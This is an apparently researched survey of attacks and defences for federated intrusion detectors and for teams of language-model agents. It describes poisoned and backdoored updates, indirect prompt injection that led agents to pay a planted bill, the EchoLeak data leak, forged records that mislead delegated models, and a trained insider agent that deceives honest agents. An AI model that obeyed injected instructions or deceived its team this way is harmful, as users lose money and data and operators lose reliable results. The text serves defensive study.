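An infected device can influence an update only through the traffic it sends, whereas an attacker who controls the gateway can write any numbers into the update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so false data can produce only those values, but a false update can contain any value. Taking over a gateway is harder than infecting a smart plug, although *DÏoT* points out that a malicious user has physical access to the gateway in their own home.

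Suppose ten gateways with equal amounts of data each send an update for one model parameter. Nine send +1 and the tenth, which an attacker controls, sends −20. The average is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, so the parameter moves the wrong way. The attacker can produce any average a by sending 10a − 9. As with the ten thermometers in the hall, the median withstands the false value. It is still +1, and so is the mean after the server drops the highest and lowest values.

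The attacker can also exploit the weights in the average. If 99 gateways have 3,000 records each and one has 300,000, that one gateway determines about half of the average. Capping the number of records per gateway removes this advantage. Shejwalkar and colleagues found such a cap very effective against poisoned data, for the related reason that training on more false records produces a larger and more harmful update.

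### Four replacements for the average

With the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the median of each parameter separately. This method requires no estimate of how many gateways are sending false updates, as long as most are honest.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. The server drops the β highest and β lowest values and averages the rest. This works only if β is at least the number of false updates and less than half the total number of updates, so the operator needs a good upper estimate of how many updates are false.

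Krum compares whole updates. With m gateways, at most c of them false, the server does the following:

1. For each update, it finds the m − c − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those updates.
3. It adopts the update with the smallest total and ignores all the others.

In the example, m = 10 and c = 1, so the server compares each update with its seven nearest neighbours. The squared distances add up to 0 for each honest update and 7 × 21² = 3,087 for the false one, so Krum chooses +1. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires c to be less than (m − 2)/2. A variant, multi-Krum, selects several updates in this way and averages them.

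Norm clipping limits the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length exceeds a threshold τ, the server multiplies the update by τ divided by its length, then averages as usual. With τ = 2, the false −20 becomes −2 and the average is 0.7. False updates still count toward the average, but with n equally weighted gateways, each one can move it by at most τ/n per round. The server needs a sensible τ, but not the number of gateways that send false updates.

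The rules also differ in how much computation they need. Clipping needs little more than averaging does. Krum measures the distance between every pair of updates, so with 5,000 gateways it makes about 12.5 million comparisons of complete models in each round.

### Honest homes that look like attackers

All these rules except clipping work best when honest updates resemble each other. Suppose three honest homes send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for three parameters. The average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which keeps a third of each update. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing. Krum would at best keep one home's update and discard the other two.

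Training a separate model for each type of device reduces this problem but does not remove it. The same camera sends different traffic in a home where it records all day than in one where it records only when something moves. A detector for whole networks has to handle much larger differences.

The table shows the effect on accuracy. The first column of figures comes from a test by Shejwalkar and colleagues in which 1,000 clients with differing data learned to classify photographs without any attack. The other two columns give the average accuracy in recognising handwritten digits under attacks that send false updates. They come from *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares 15 attacks and 17 defences.

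| Rule | No attack, differing data | Under attack, similar data | Under attack, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 86.6% | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 72.6% | 39.8% |
| Krum | 46.9% | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | 70.3% | 46.0% |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% | 82.6% | 61.8% |
| FLTrust | not tested | 95.4% | 88.3% |

Krum lost 40 percentage points even without an attack, because it uses only one client's update in each round. The median did very well when clients had similar data but lost most of its advantage when their data differed. In that case, Krum and the trimmed mean were no better than a plain average.

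The last rule in the table, FLTrust, compares each update with one that the server computes from a small set of clean data. The server gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction and scales them all to the same length. FLTrust therefore doesn't need most clients to be honest, much as a plant can check its sensors against a technician's own readings. The operator of a home detector could collect clean data from devices in a laboratory, but the data would have to cover the ways people use those devices at home.

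Exclusion also has a drawback that average accuracy can hide. Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, simulated ten oilfield sites jointly training an intrusion detector and found that multi-Krum systematically excluded the sites with unusual traffic. Among home networks, a household with a rare device would still receive the joint detector, but the detector would never have learned from that device and would probably raise many false alarms there.

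A newer rule is designed to keep these contributions. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) gives updates less weight when they are far from the coordinate-wise median and does not penalize small deviations. With up to 40% of clients sending false updates, it was up to 42 percentage points more accurate than the older robust rules. Against stealthy attacks, it matched plain averaging. That spares honest clients, but it also suggests that the rule adds little protection against well-hidden false updates.

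### Hiding among honest differences

A false update can do harm without being extreme. The attack A Little Is Enough, which Zhang and colleagues included in their comparison, shifts each parameter by a small multiple of the spread among honest updates. Suppose 80 honest gateways send normally distributed values for one parameter, and 20 false gateways all send a value 0.29 standard deviations above the honest mean. About 49 honest values lie below the false value and 31 above it, so the false value is the median.

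If the 20 gateways sent enormous values instead, the median would move only slightly further, to about 0.32 standard deviations. The attacker therefore loses little influence by sending values that look ordinary. The attacker can also push in the same direction every round, and the possible shift is larger when honest homes differ more from one another.

Distance checks leave an attacker similar room. Another attack in the comparison makes a false update as harmful as possible while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most different honest updates are from each other. One household with very unusual devices can therefore let the attacker send an update that differs much more from the honest ones.

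Backdoors are especially easy to hide because they change the model's response to traffic that honest homes never produce, so those homes' updates do little to correct it. The Neurotoxin attack makes a backdoor last longer by altering mainly the parameters that honest clients hardly change. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, one of the simplest backdoors still worked about 73% of the time on handwritten digits and 74% on photographs, averaged over the defences.

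Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested backdoors on three sets of network traffic, usually with two malicious clients out of ten. The trigger was a fixed amount added to some measurements of the traffic, and it made the detector classify an attack as harmless. On one data set, they varied the trigger's size. A trigger of half a standard deviation worked 40% of the time without a defence, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with their own method, RepGuard, which, like FLTrust, relies on clean data. A trigger of two standard deviations or more worked almost every time, with or without a defence.

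On another data set, however, the defences cut the success rate of an even larger trigger from nearly 100% to between 40% and 59%. Results varied widely between repeated runs, and one method's apparent advantage over another disappeared when Tusar and Sazid increased the number of runs from three to six. A single run of such an experiment is therefore weak evidence.

### Private updates are harder to inspect

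Federated learning keeps traffic data in the home, but updates can still reveal something about it. In the oilfield simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues estimated each site's mix of traffic types from its update, and their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true values. A home's update might similarly reveal which devices a family uses most.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Suppose one gateway's update is +1 and another's is −20. The two gateways share a secret random number, say 7, which the first adds to its update and the second subtracts. The server receives 8 and −27, which add up to −19, just as the true updates do. Real systems draw the secret numbers from such a large range that each masked value looks random.

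The server can still compute an average this way, but it can no longer detect that one gateway sent −20. The median of masked values is meaningless, and Krum would measure distances between random numbers. *PoCQ* (2026) points out that the usual robust rules need one party with access to every update, so they also can't be used in networks where clients exchange updates directly with each other.

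Aljumaily and colleagues propose a compromise with two servers, run by separate organisations. Each site splits every number in its update into two random-looking shares, for example −20 into 35 and −55, and sends one to each server. The servers jointly test whether the update is too long and whether its direction is roughly consistent with an update computed from clean data. The tests reveal only whether each site passed, and the servers then add up the accepted updates.

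In the simulation, an attacker who knew the tests controlled three of the ten sites. The detector's F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.64 with this method and 0.05 with plain averaging. Multi-Krum, which requires access to all the individual updates, scored 0.69, so keeping them private made the detector somewhat less robust. The score of 0.64 also depended on clipping the updates that passed the tests. Without clipping, a false update could be almost three times as long as a typical honest one and still pass the length test, and three such updates could outweigh seven honest ones.

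The method stops protecting privacy if the two servers share their information with each other. Backdoors also passed its tests, which is unsurprising because even rules with full access to the data often miss them. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated some of the cryptography and assumed it worked perfectly, so the resources a real system would need are still uncertain.

The clean data was essential. When the servers used the previous round's combined update as the reference instead, the attacker gradually shifted that reference until the tests accepted false updates and rejected honest ones, and the F1 score fell to 0.01. Reputation scores fail the same way when participants that send false reports help decide which reports count as correct.

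### How many clients can an attacker control?

Researchers disagree about how much these attacks matter in practice. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) designed attacks specifically to defeat the robust rules. The attacker estimates which way each parameter would move without an attack, then pushes it the other way as far as the rule allows.

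Krum scores each update by adding up the distances to its nearest neighbours, so near-identical false updates improve each other's scores. With 100 clients, 20 of them false, it counts the 78 nearest neighbours. A false update has 19 near-copies at almost no distance, so it only has to be fairly close to 59 honest updates, while an honest update needs 78 close neighbours among clients with differing data.

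The table shows how often a neural network misread handwritten digits when 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. The attacker knew the rule and the data on the compromised clients, but nothing about the honest clients' data.

| Rule | No attack | Clients train on flipped labels | Clients send crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 6% | 16% | 28% |

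False labels alone did little damage to Krum and the trimmed mean. *BRFID* (2026) likewise reports that a joint intrusion detector stayed accurate when one of three clients flipped its labels, although three clients are too few to show much. Crafted updates are far more dangerous. The rules failed against them even though Fang and colleagues gave the rules the true number of malicious clients, which a real operator would not know.

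Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that such attacks work under these conditions, but argue that the conditions are unrealistic. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so controlling 20% of them would take 200 million phones. They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for an attacker who poisons data, and 0.01% for one who has to break into phones to send false updates. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 each, before any work on the attack.

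Large systems also use only a few randomly chosen clients in each round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious client. If 20% are malicious, practically every round does.

With these small shares of malicious clients, the damage was modest. On photographs, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack, 85.1% when 0.1% of clients used poisoned data, and 82.9% when 0.01% sent false updates. On a set of shopping records, false updates lowered accuracy more, from 85.4% to 76.4%. With a robust rule, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point even when 1% of clients were malicious, and simple norm clipping protected the model about as well as rules that need more computation.

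The figures for plain averaging probably understate the damage, because Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the model's highest accuracy at any point in training. One enormous false update can wreck a plain average, so an operator would get the reported accuracy only by noticing the damage and going back to an earlier model. Clipping prevents this sudden damage. When 0.1% of clients sent false updates over 5,000 rounds, accuracy with clipping fell by less than five percentage points.

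The two papers are compatible, because robust rules can fail badly when a fifth of the clients are malicious, while clipping is usually enough when one in a thousand is. But Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy, not backdoors. They also assumed that the operator can keep out fake clients, which Waze could not do.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors under more realistic conditions. Between 1% and 10% of 100 clients were malicious, the server chose ten clients at random in each round, and the clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. A client with a one-in-ten chance of selection has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row, so attacks that need steady participation are much less effective.

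In idealised tests, several backdoors worked almost every time. Under the realistic conditions, some remained reliable on photographs and text, but results on tables of records were mixed. One backdoor worked well on hospital records, while three others rarely did. Another succeeded on shopping records at one particular share of malicious clients, but it also ruined the model's normal accuracy, which an operator would notice. Chen and colleagues used plain averaging with no defence and did not test network traffic. It is unclear which of their results best applies to the home detector, which reads sequences of packets somewhat as a language model reads words.

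They also found that only three of 14 platforms for federated learning listed a robust rule such as Krum. If the attacks are as limited as Shejwalkar and colleagues believe, this omission is mostly acceptable, but a platform that doesn't even clip updates is vulnerable to a single very large one.

Researchers disagree about what share of participants an attacker could realistically compromise. The 1–10% that Chen and colleagues call practical is between 10 and 1,000 times the limits proposed in 2021. The share may be higher for home networks than for phones, because the attacker in the original experiment needs only household devices, many of which have poor security. Each model also covers only one type of device. If 500 participating homes own a certain weather station, an attacker can reach 20% by infecting 100 of them, and one flaw in the station's software could expose all 500. None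 of these studies measures how many homes with the same device are infected at once. An operator needs that number more than another comparison of averaging rules.

### Testing the joint model on known malware

Tusar and Sazid gave the server the attacker's exact trigger so that it could test each client's model for the backdoor. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 49% to 12%. They consider knowing the trigger an unrealistic advantage that has made some published defences look better than they are, which is a fair criticism when the trigger is an arbitrary pattern hidden in network traffic.

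In the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, however, the trigger is the malware's own traffic, and security companies have recordings of Mirai traffic. The operator could test every new joint model on these recordings before sending it to the homes. If the new model accepts traffic that the previous one flagged, the operator can withhold the new model and look for the cause. To catch a slow change, the operator should also compare each new model with the first one, which was trained on traffic from devices presumed clean. This check needs only the joint model, so it works even when secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

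Malware that nobody has recorded would still get through. To counter it, Nguyen and colleagues suggest better filtering at the gateways, which have access to traffic that the server does not. A gateway could keep the first clean model and train only on traffic that both this model and the current one classify as normal. The detector would then adapt more slowly when a software update legitimately changes how a device behaves.

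## Teams of language-model agents with a corrupted member or message

The gateways in the previous section sent numbers to their server, but language-model agents send each other text, which can carry instructions as well as facts. A false reading can shift one estimate, while an agent that obeys a planted instruction may treat everything it reads afterwards differently, and may pass the instruction on to other agents.

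An agent of this kind is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a web browser, a file store or a payment system. A team typically works like this:

1. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, splits a task and hands the parts to other agents.
2. Those agents read outside data, such as web pages, emails or files.
3. They report their findings in ordinary sentences, and may save notes in a memory that the whole team shares.
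4. The orchestrator, which is the fusion centre here, combines the reports and gives an answer or takes an action, such as paying a bill.

Suppose such a team controls the heating in the hall with ten thermometers, and one agent reads the maintenance log. If an attacker adds a false reading for one thermometer to the log, the median barely changes. If the attacker adds an instruction to ignore the other nine thermometers, and the agent obeys, the median excludes the nine correct readings. If the agent also copies the instruction into the shared memory, the team may still ignore those thermometers the next day, even if someone has deleted the original from the log.

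Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) explains that it works because a model receives its operator's instructions and the outside text together, with nothing to separate them.

Discussion can make an injected instruction more effective. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o agents whose only task was to update an address. A planted text led them to a bill that asked for payment. An agent working alone read the bill but only updated the address. In a team of five, two agents at first recommended paying. After one round of discussion, all five recommended it, and the orchestrator sent the money.

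Commercial products have had this weakness too. In June 2025 the security company Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Instructions hidden in an email could make the assistant leak internal data when the user later asked about something else. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak involved a single assistant and researchers found it first, so it is not evidence that anyone has used the weakness against a team of agents.

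### An intrusion detector that looks up past cases

Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, tested both false facts and injected instructions on one system. Their detector stores 2,000 labelled descriptions of past network traffic, 200 for each of ten kinds, one of which is harmless. For each new connection, it retrieves the five most similar descriptions, and a small language model, Mistral-7B, uses them to classify the connection. In the full design, the detector is the first of three agents. The second writes a report and the third responds, for example by blocking the sender. Apurba and colleagues evaluated only the detector, but if it classified an attack as harmless, the other two agents would presumably do nothing.

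They poisoned the collection by adding descriptions of real attacks labeled "benign". The descriptions were accurate, so the detector was likely to retrieve them when a similar attack arrived. This poisoning resembles the false labels in the pump example, but it needs no retraining and works as soon as the detector retrieves a mislabeled record.

The defence lowers the rank of suspicious records instead of deleting them. Its main part compares each record with the average record of each kind. For example, if a record labelled "benign" is 0.8 away from the average benign record but only 0.2 away from the average record of some attack, its penalty is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. The detector subtracts 0.3 times this penalty from the record's similarity score. A second part penalises records that are unlike the new traffic, and a third penalises text that looks like an instruction.

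The table shows the F1 score (1 is perfect), averaged over the ten kinds of traffic, in tests with 499 connections.

| False records added, as a share of the collection | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

Apurba and colleagues report that the defended detector "recovers" 57% of the clean score at 30% poisoning, but the undefended detector keeps 62%, so the defence made things slightly worse. They suggest that lowering the rank of some records also pushes useful honest ones out of the top five. A stricter filter that removed records altogether did even worse. The researchers calibrated the label check before they added any false records, an advantage that a real operator might lack.

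The detector was poor even without an attack. A conventional decision-tree classifier scored 0.678 on the same connections. In a separate test, the five retrieved records included one of the right kind only 19% of the time. These numbers are therefore weak evidence of how poisoning would affect a better detector.

The injection test added an instruction to one retrieved record. The instruction changed 0.6% to 2.4% of the verdicts when the model also received four other records, and 35% to 55% when it received only that one. Retrieving several documents is therefore an easy protection, but it probably fails if the attacker can plant several that rank highly. The defence could not help with a single document, because there was no other document to rank above it. With five documents, it sometimes made the results worse. For one instruction that claimed an administrator's authority, the F1 score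 fell from 0.240 without the defence to 0.161 with it.

### Chains and hierarchies

Larger models are better at ignoring instructions in the data they read. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) found that agents resisted explicit instructions in every setting they tested, but that false records without instructions were much more effective.

Wang and Mannby used two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, in which a strong model can delegate reading to a cheaper one. The agents had to use a store of files to answer 180 questions about invented facts. For each question, the files contained the true record and one or more forged ones. Each forgery could be identified because it was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked the reference line that genuine records had.

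When Claude Opus 5 searched the files itself, a set of five forged documents misled it once in 180 questions. When it delegated the search to Claude Haiku 4.5, the team gave the forged answer 75 times. In Codex, a forged archivist's note never misled GPT-5.6-sol when the model worked alone, but it misled the team 44 times when the weaker GPT-5.6-terra did the reading. Delegating to a copy of the strong model caused at most one error in either tool, so the errors came mainly from using a weaker model as the reader.

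The paper's title overstates the result a little, because Haiku alone accepted the five forgeries 136 times, far more often than the team did. A different forgery, a notice of correction, misled GPT-5.6-sol, a strong model, 172 times without delegation. When Wang and Mannby removed both clues from that notice, leaving nothing for a careful reader to notice, the strong models in both tools accepted it almost every time.

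Another experiment used a simple chain, in which an attacker persuaded a worker agent and the worker reported its conclusion to a stronger agent. The five strong agents gave wrong answers 95% to 98% of the time when they had only the report, which is unsurprising, since they had nothing to check it against. When they also received the original text, they made no errors in 780 trials.

Adding reviewers may not protect a team from a false message if they read the same reports. Bappy and colleagues built a ten-agent team that included a reviewer, a critic and a final validator. Once the team had accepted a false message, it recovered in at most 22% of cases, whether it ran on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5.

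A corrupted agent's position matters as much as the team's shape. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) measured how often teams complied with harmful requests, rather than how often they gave wrong answers. In a chain, the rate rose from 18% to 43% when the agent that solves the task was compromised, but only to 19% when the agent that makes the final decision was compromised. In a hierarchy, it rose from 20% to 53% when the agent that combines the reports was compromised, but only to 27% when one of the agents reporting to it was. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) likewise found that an error introduced at the central agent of a star-shaped team spread to the whole system in every test of one popular framework.

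Earlier results do not settle which structure is safest, partly because a hierarchy can tolerate a faulty subordinate well and still fail completely if its top agent is corrupted. In a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, summarised in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), faulty agents reduced a hierarchy's performance by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures.

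Sending evidence by a second route helps teams cope with accidental message faults. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed or altered messages in teams working on 100 tasks. Chains and hierarchies completed about 3% of the affected tasks. A chain with an extra link, which carried the worker's evidence directly to the final agent, completed 53%. Switching to this structure rescued many more failed runs than switching models did. The extra link helped because it carried an unaltered copy of the evidence, so it would not have helped if the worker had sent false evidence.

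Zhou and colleagues also found that omissions are especially hard to notice. When a message lost part of its content but still read normally, 76% of the resulting failures raised no immediate warning. A missing field is obvious in a numerical message with a fixed number of fields, but a paragraph can still look complete with a sentence missing.

### Open discussion

In an open discussion, every agent answers the question, reads the others' answers and may change its own. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) put one malicious agent in a group with three honest agents that ran on the model Qwen3.5-9B. They counted only the honest agents' final answers, so the malicious agent could affect the result only by persuading them.

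Researchers trained a smaller model to act as a corrupted insider in a team of language-model agents, first on about 3,000 recorded discussions and then in about 3,000 live ones. It learned to present plausible derivations of a wrong answer and to claim that the group already agreed on it. The trained insider lowered the honest agents' accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions from 69% to 25%, while an untrained one lowered it only to 61%. Another language model read the transcripts to find the insider and identified it in 13% of discussions.

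Liu and colleagues obtained much milder results with five agents and an orchestrator that read the discussion and gave the final answer. The lying agents followed written instructions and had no special training. The table compares these experiments with the ones on chains and hierarchies. The last three rows include only questions that the team answered correctly before the attack.

| Structure | Honest models | Corrupted part | Wrong before | Wrong after |
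|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | five strong models, tested in turn | worker's report | 0% | 95–98% |
| Hierarchy | Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 | five forged files | 0% | 42% |
| Hierarchy | GPT-5.6-sol and terra | one forged file | 0% | 24% |
| Discussion | three Qwen3.5-9B agents | one trained insider | 31% | 75% |
| Discussion with orchestrator | GPT-4o | one of five agents | 0% | 15% |
| Discussion with orchestrator | GPT-4o | three of five, colluding | 0% | 28% |
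| Discussion with orchestrator | GPT-6 Astra | three of five, colluding | 0% | 3% |

The tasks and attackers in the table differ too much to rank the structures. In the last two rows, three of the five agents gave false answers, which would win a majority vote every time. The orchestrator did better because it weighed the evidence behind each answer. This makes the orchestrator the part most worth protecting. When Liu and colleagues corrupted it directly, the answer was wrong every time.

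Nobody has tested GPT-6 Astra against an insider trained like the one in Ju and colleagues' study, so its 3% result shows resistance only to fairly simple lies. A trained attacker could probably do better.

### Does voting help?

Even without an attacker, a vote among agents is less reliable than it seems. If five agents each err 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases, as with the five honest radios. If the five are copies that always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent.

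Real models fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was φ = 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes for k models:

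k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Adding more models of the same kind could never make the group equivalent to more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about them too, but other tasks show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, compared with 90.5% for the best one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas human forecasters'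 errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

A correlation of 0.39 would remove much of the benefit in the five-agent example. Suppose all five agents give the same result in 39% of cases and err independently in the rest. The majority is then wrong in about 4.4% of cases (0.39 × 10% + 0.61 × 0.9%), roughly five times the rate for independent agents.

Even the average correlation between models can underestimate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times as many as predicted from the correlations between pairs. Voting cannot fix those cases because no model has the right answer. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

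Mixing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation is ρ, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When measured from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. If two models each err 10% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both err from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates at the higher correlation would reduce it to 2.0%. In the same data, mixing families made almost no consistent difference to shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found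 that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so using better models doesn't remove the problem either.

An attacker benefits from this similarity. Under the first counting rule, a vote among five agents can tolerate two liars, but a forged document that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead the other four if they read it too. Giving the agents different sources may therefore protect a team more than giving them different models. Liu and colleagues poisoned the document collections of three agents out of five, and the attack succeeded about three quarters as often as it did against a single agent with a poisoned collection.

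### Filtering what agents tell each other

Several defences adapt methods used in robot teams, and they work best when the agents exchange numbers. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that language-model agents can fail to agree on a number even when a suitable algorithm would succeed, and that filtering out extreme values restores agreement when all the agents can communicate. Sentences have no highest or lowest value, so a filter for them needs another way to choose which messages to drop.

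Confidence is a poor basis for weighting agents' answers if the agents report it themselves. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that teams performed well even with six malicious agents out of seven. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the earlier paper's method of weighting answers by confidence on a team of seven agents, one of which lied and always claimed to be certain. The agents' average accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 69% to 14%.

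Lee and colleagues instead have each agent score the answers it receives and drop up to F of those that score lower than its own. In the same test, accuracy stayed at about 70%. But Ju and colleagues found that this filter raised accuracy only from 25% to 37% against their trained insider, whose messages were designed to convince the agents doing the scoring. A version of W-MSR raised it to 46%.

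Training worked much better. Ju and colleagues collected discussions in which the insider was present, and trained the honest model to prefer the answers it gave when there was no insider. Accuracy under attack rose to 69%, and the agents also resisted a different persuasion attack. Their accuracy without an attack did not fall, as it might have if the training had made them reject good corrections. The researchers did not retrain the insider against the improved agents, so it is unclear how long the advantage would last.

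*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) proposes giving each agent in a team a credibility score, but an agent with a good record can still start sending false messages, as in the radio networks.

### Permissions, evidence and memory

The natural defence against prompt injection is to separate data from instructions. The program can fix the plan before any agent reads outside text, and accept only certain kinds of result from that text, such as a date or an amount. A document then can't add a step to the plan, but it can still supply a false date or amount. The separation is also hard to maintain in a team. Wang and Mannby point out that once a sub-agent has summarised an outside document, the summary looks like any other internal message, so the next agent can't tell which parts came from outside.

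Limited permissions work even when an agent falls for the attack. If the agents in the address task had lacked access to the payment tool, they could not have sent any money even if they had all agreed to. The limits must also apply to the orchestrator, since it made the payment. Limited permissions don't prevent wrong answers. A team that regularly handles payments also needs the tool, so the operator would have to limit amounts and recipients as well, or ask a person to confirm. Limited permissions seem the most dependable of these defences for actions that are hard to undo.

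Source labels are useful if agents pass them on to each other. In the Claude Code test with five forged files, Haiku's report mentioned the missing reference line in 96 of 180 cases. The team gave the forged answer in 22% of those cases and in 64% of the others. This does not prove that the warning reduced the number of forged answers, and in a test with another forgery the difference was too small to be conclusive.

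Passing on the evidence itself is safer than describing it. In a smaller test by Wang and Mannby, the team of agents gave the forged answer 15 times out of 40. This fell to 3 when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, and to 1 when the orchestrator was instead warned that the files might be unreliable. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance. A warning is worth including because it adds almost no work, but an attacker can write a forgery that looks genuine even to a suspicious reader. The orchestrator can also read the important records itself, though delegation then saves less work.

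Shared memory needs stricter control than messages because it affects later tasks. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) notes that shared memory makes an attack much harder to undo, and *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) cites evidence that medical teams with a shared pool of information are the most vulnerable to spreading errors. An operator can let only some agents write to the memory, and can record each note's source and which later notes relied on it. If a source turns out to be false, a program can delete everything derived from it, as a plant can remove a compromised sensor's records. To find out which source is false, someone still has to compare the note with evidence that the attacker could not have written.
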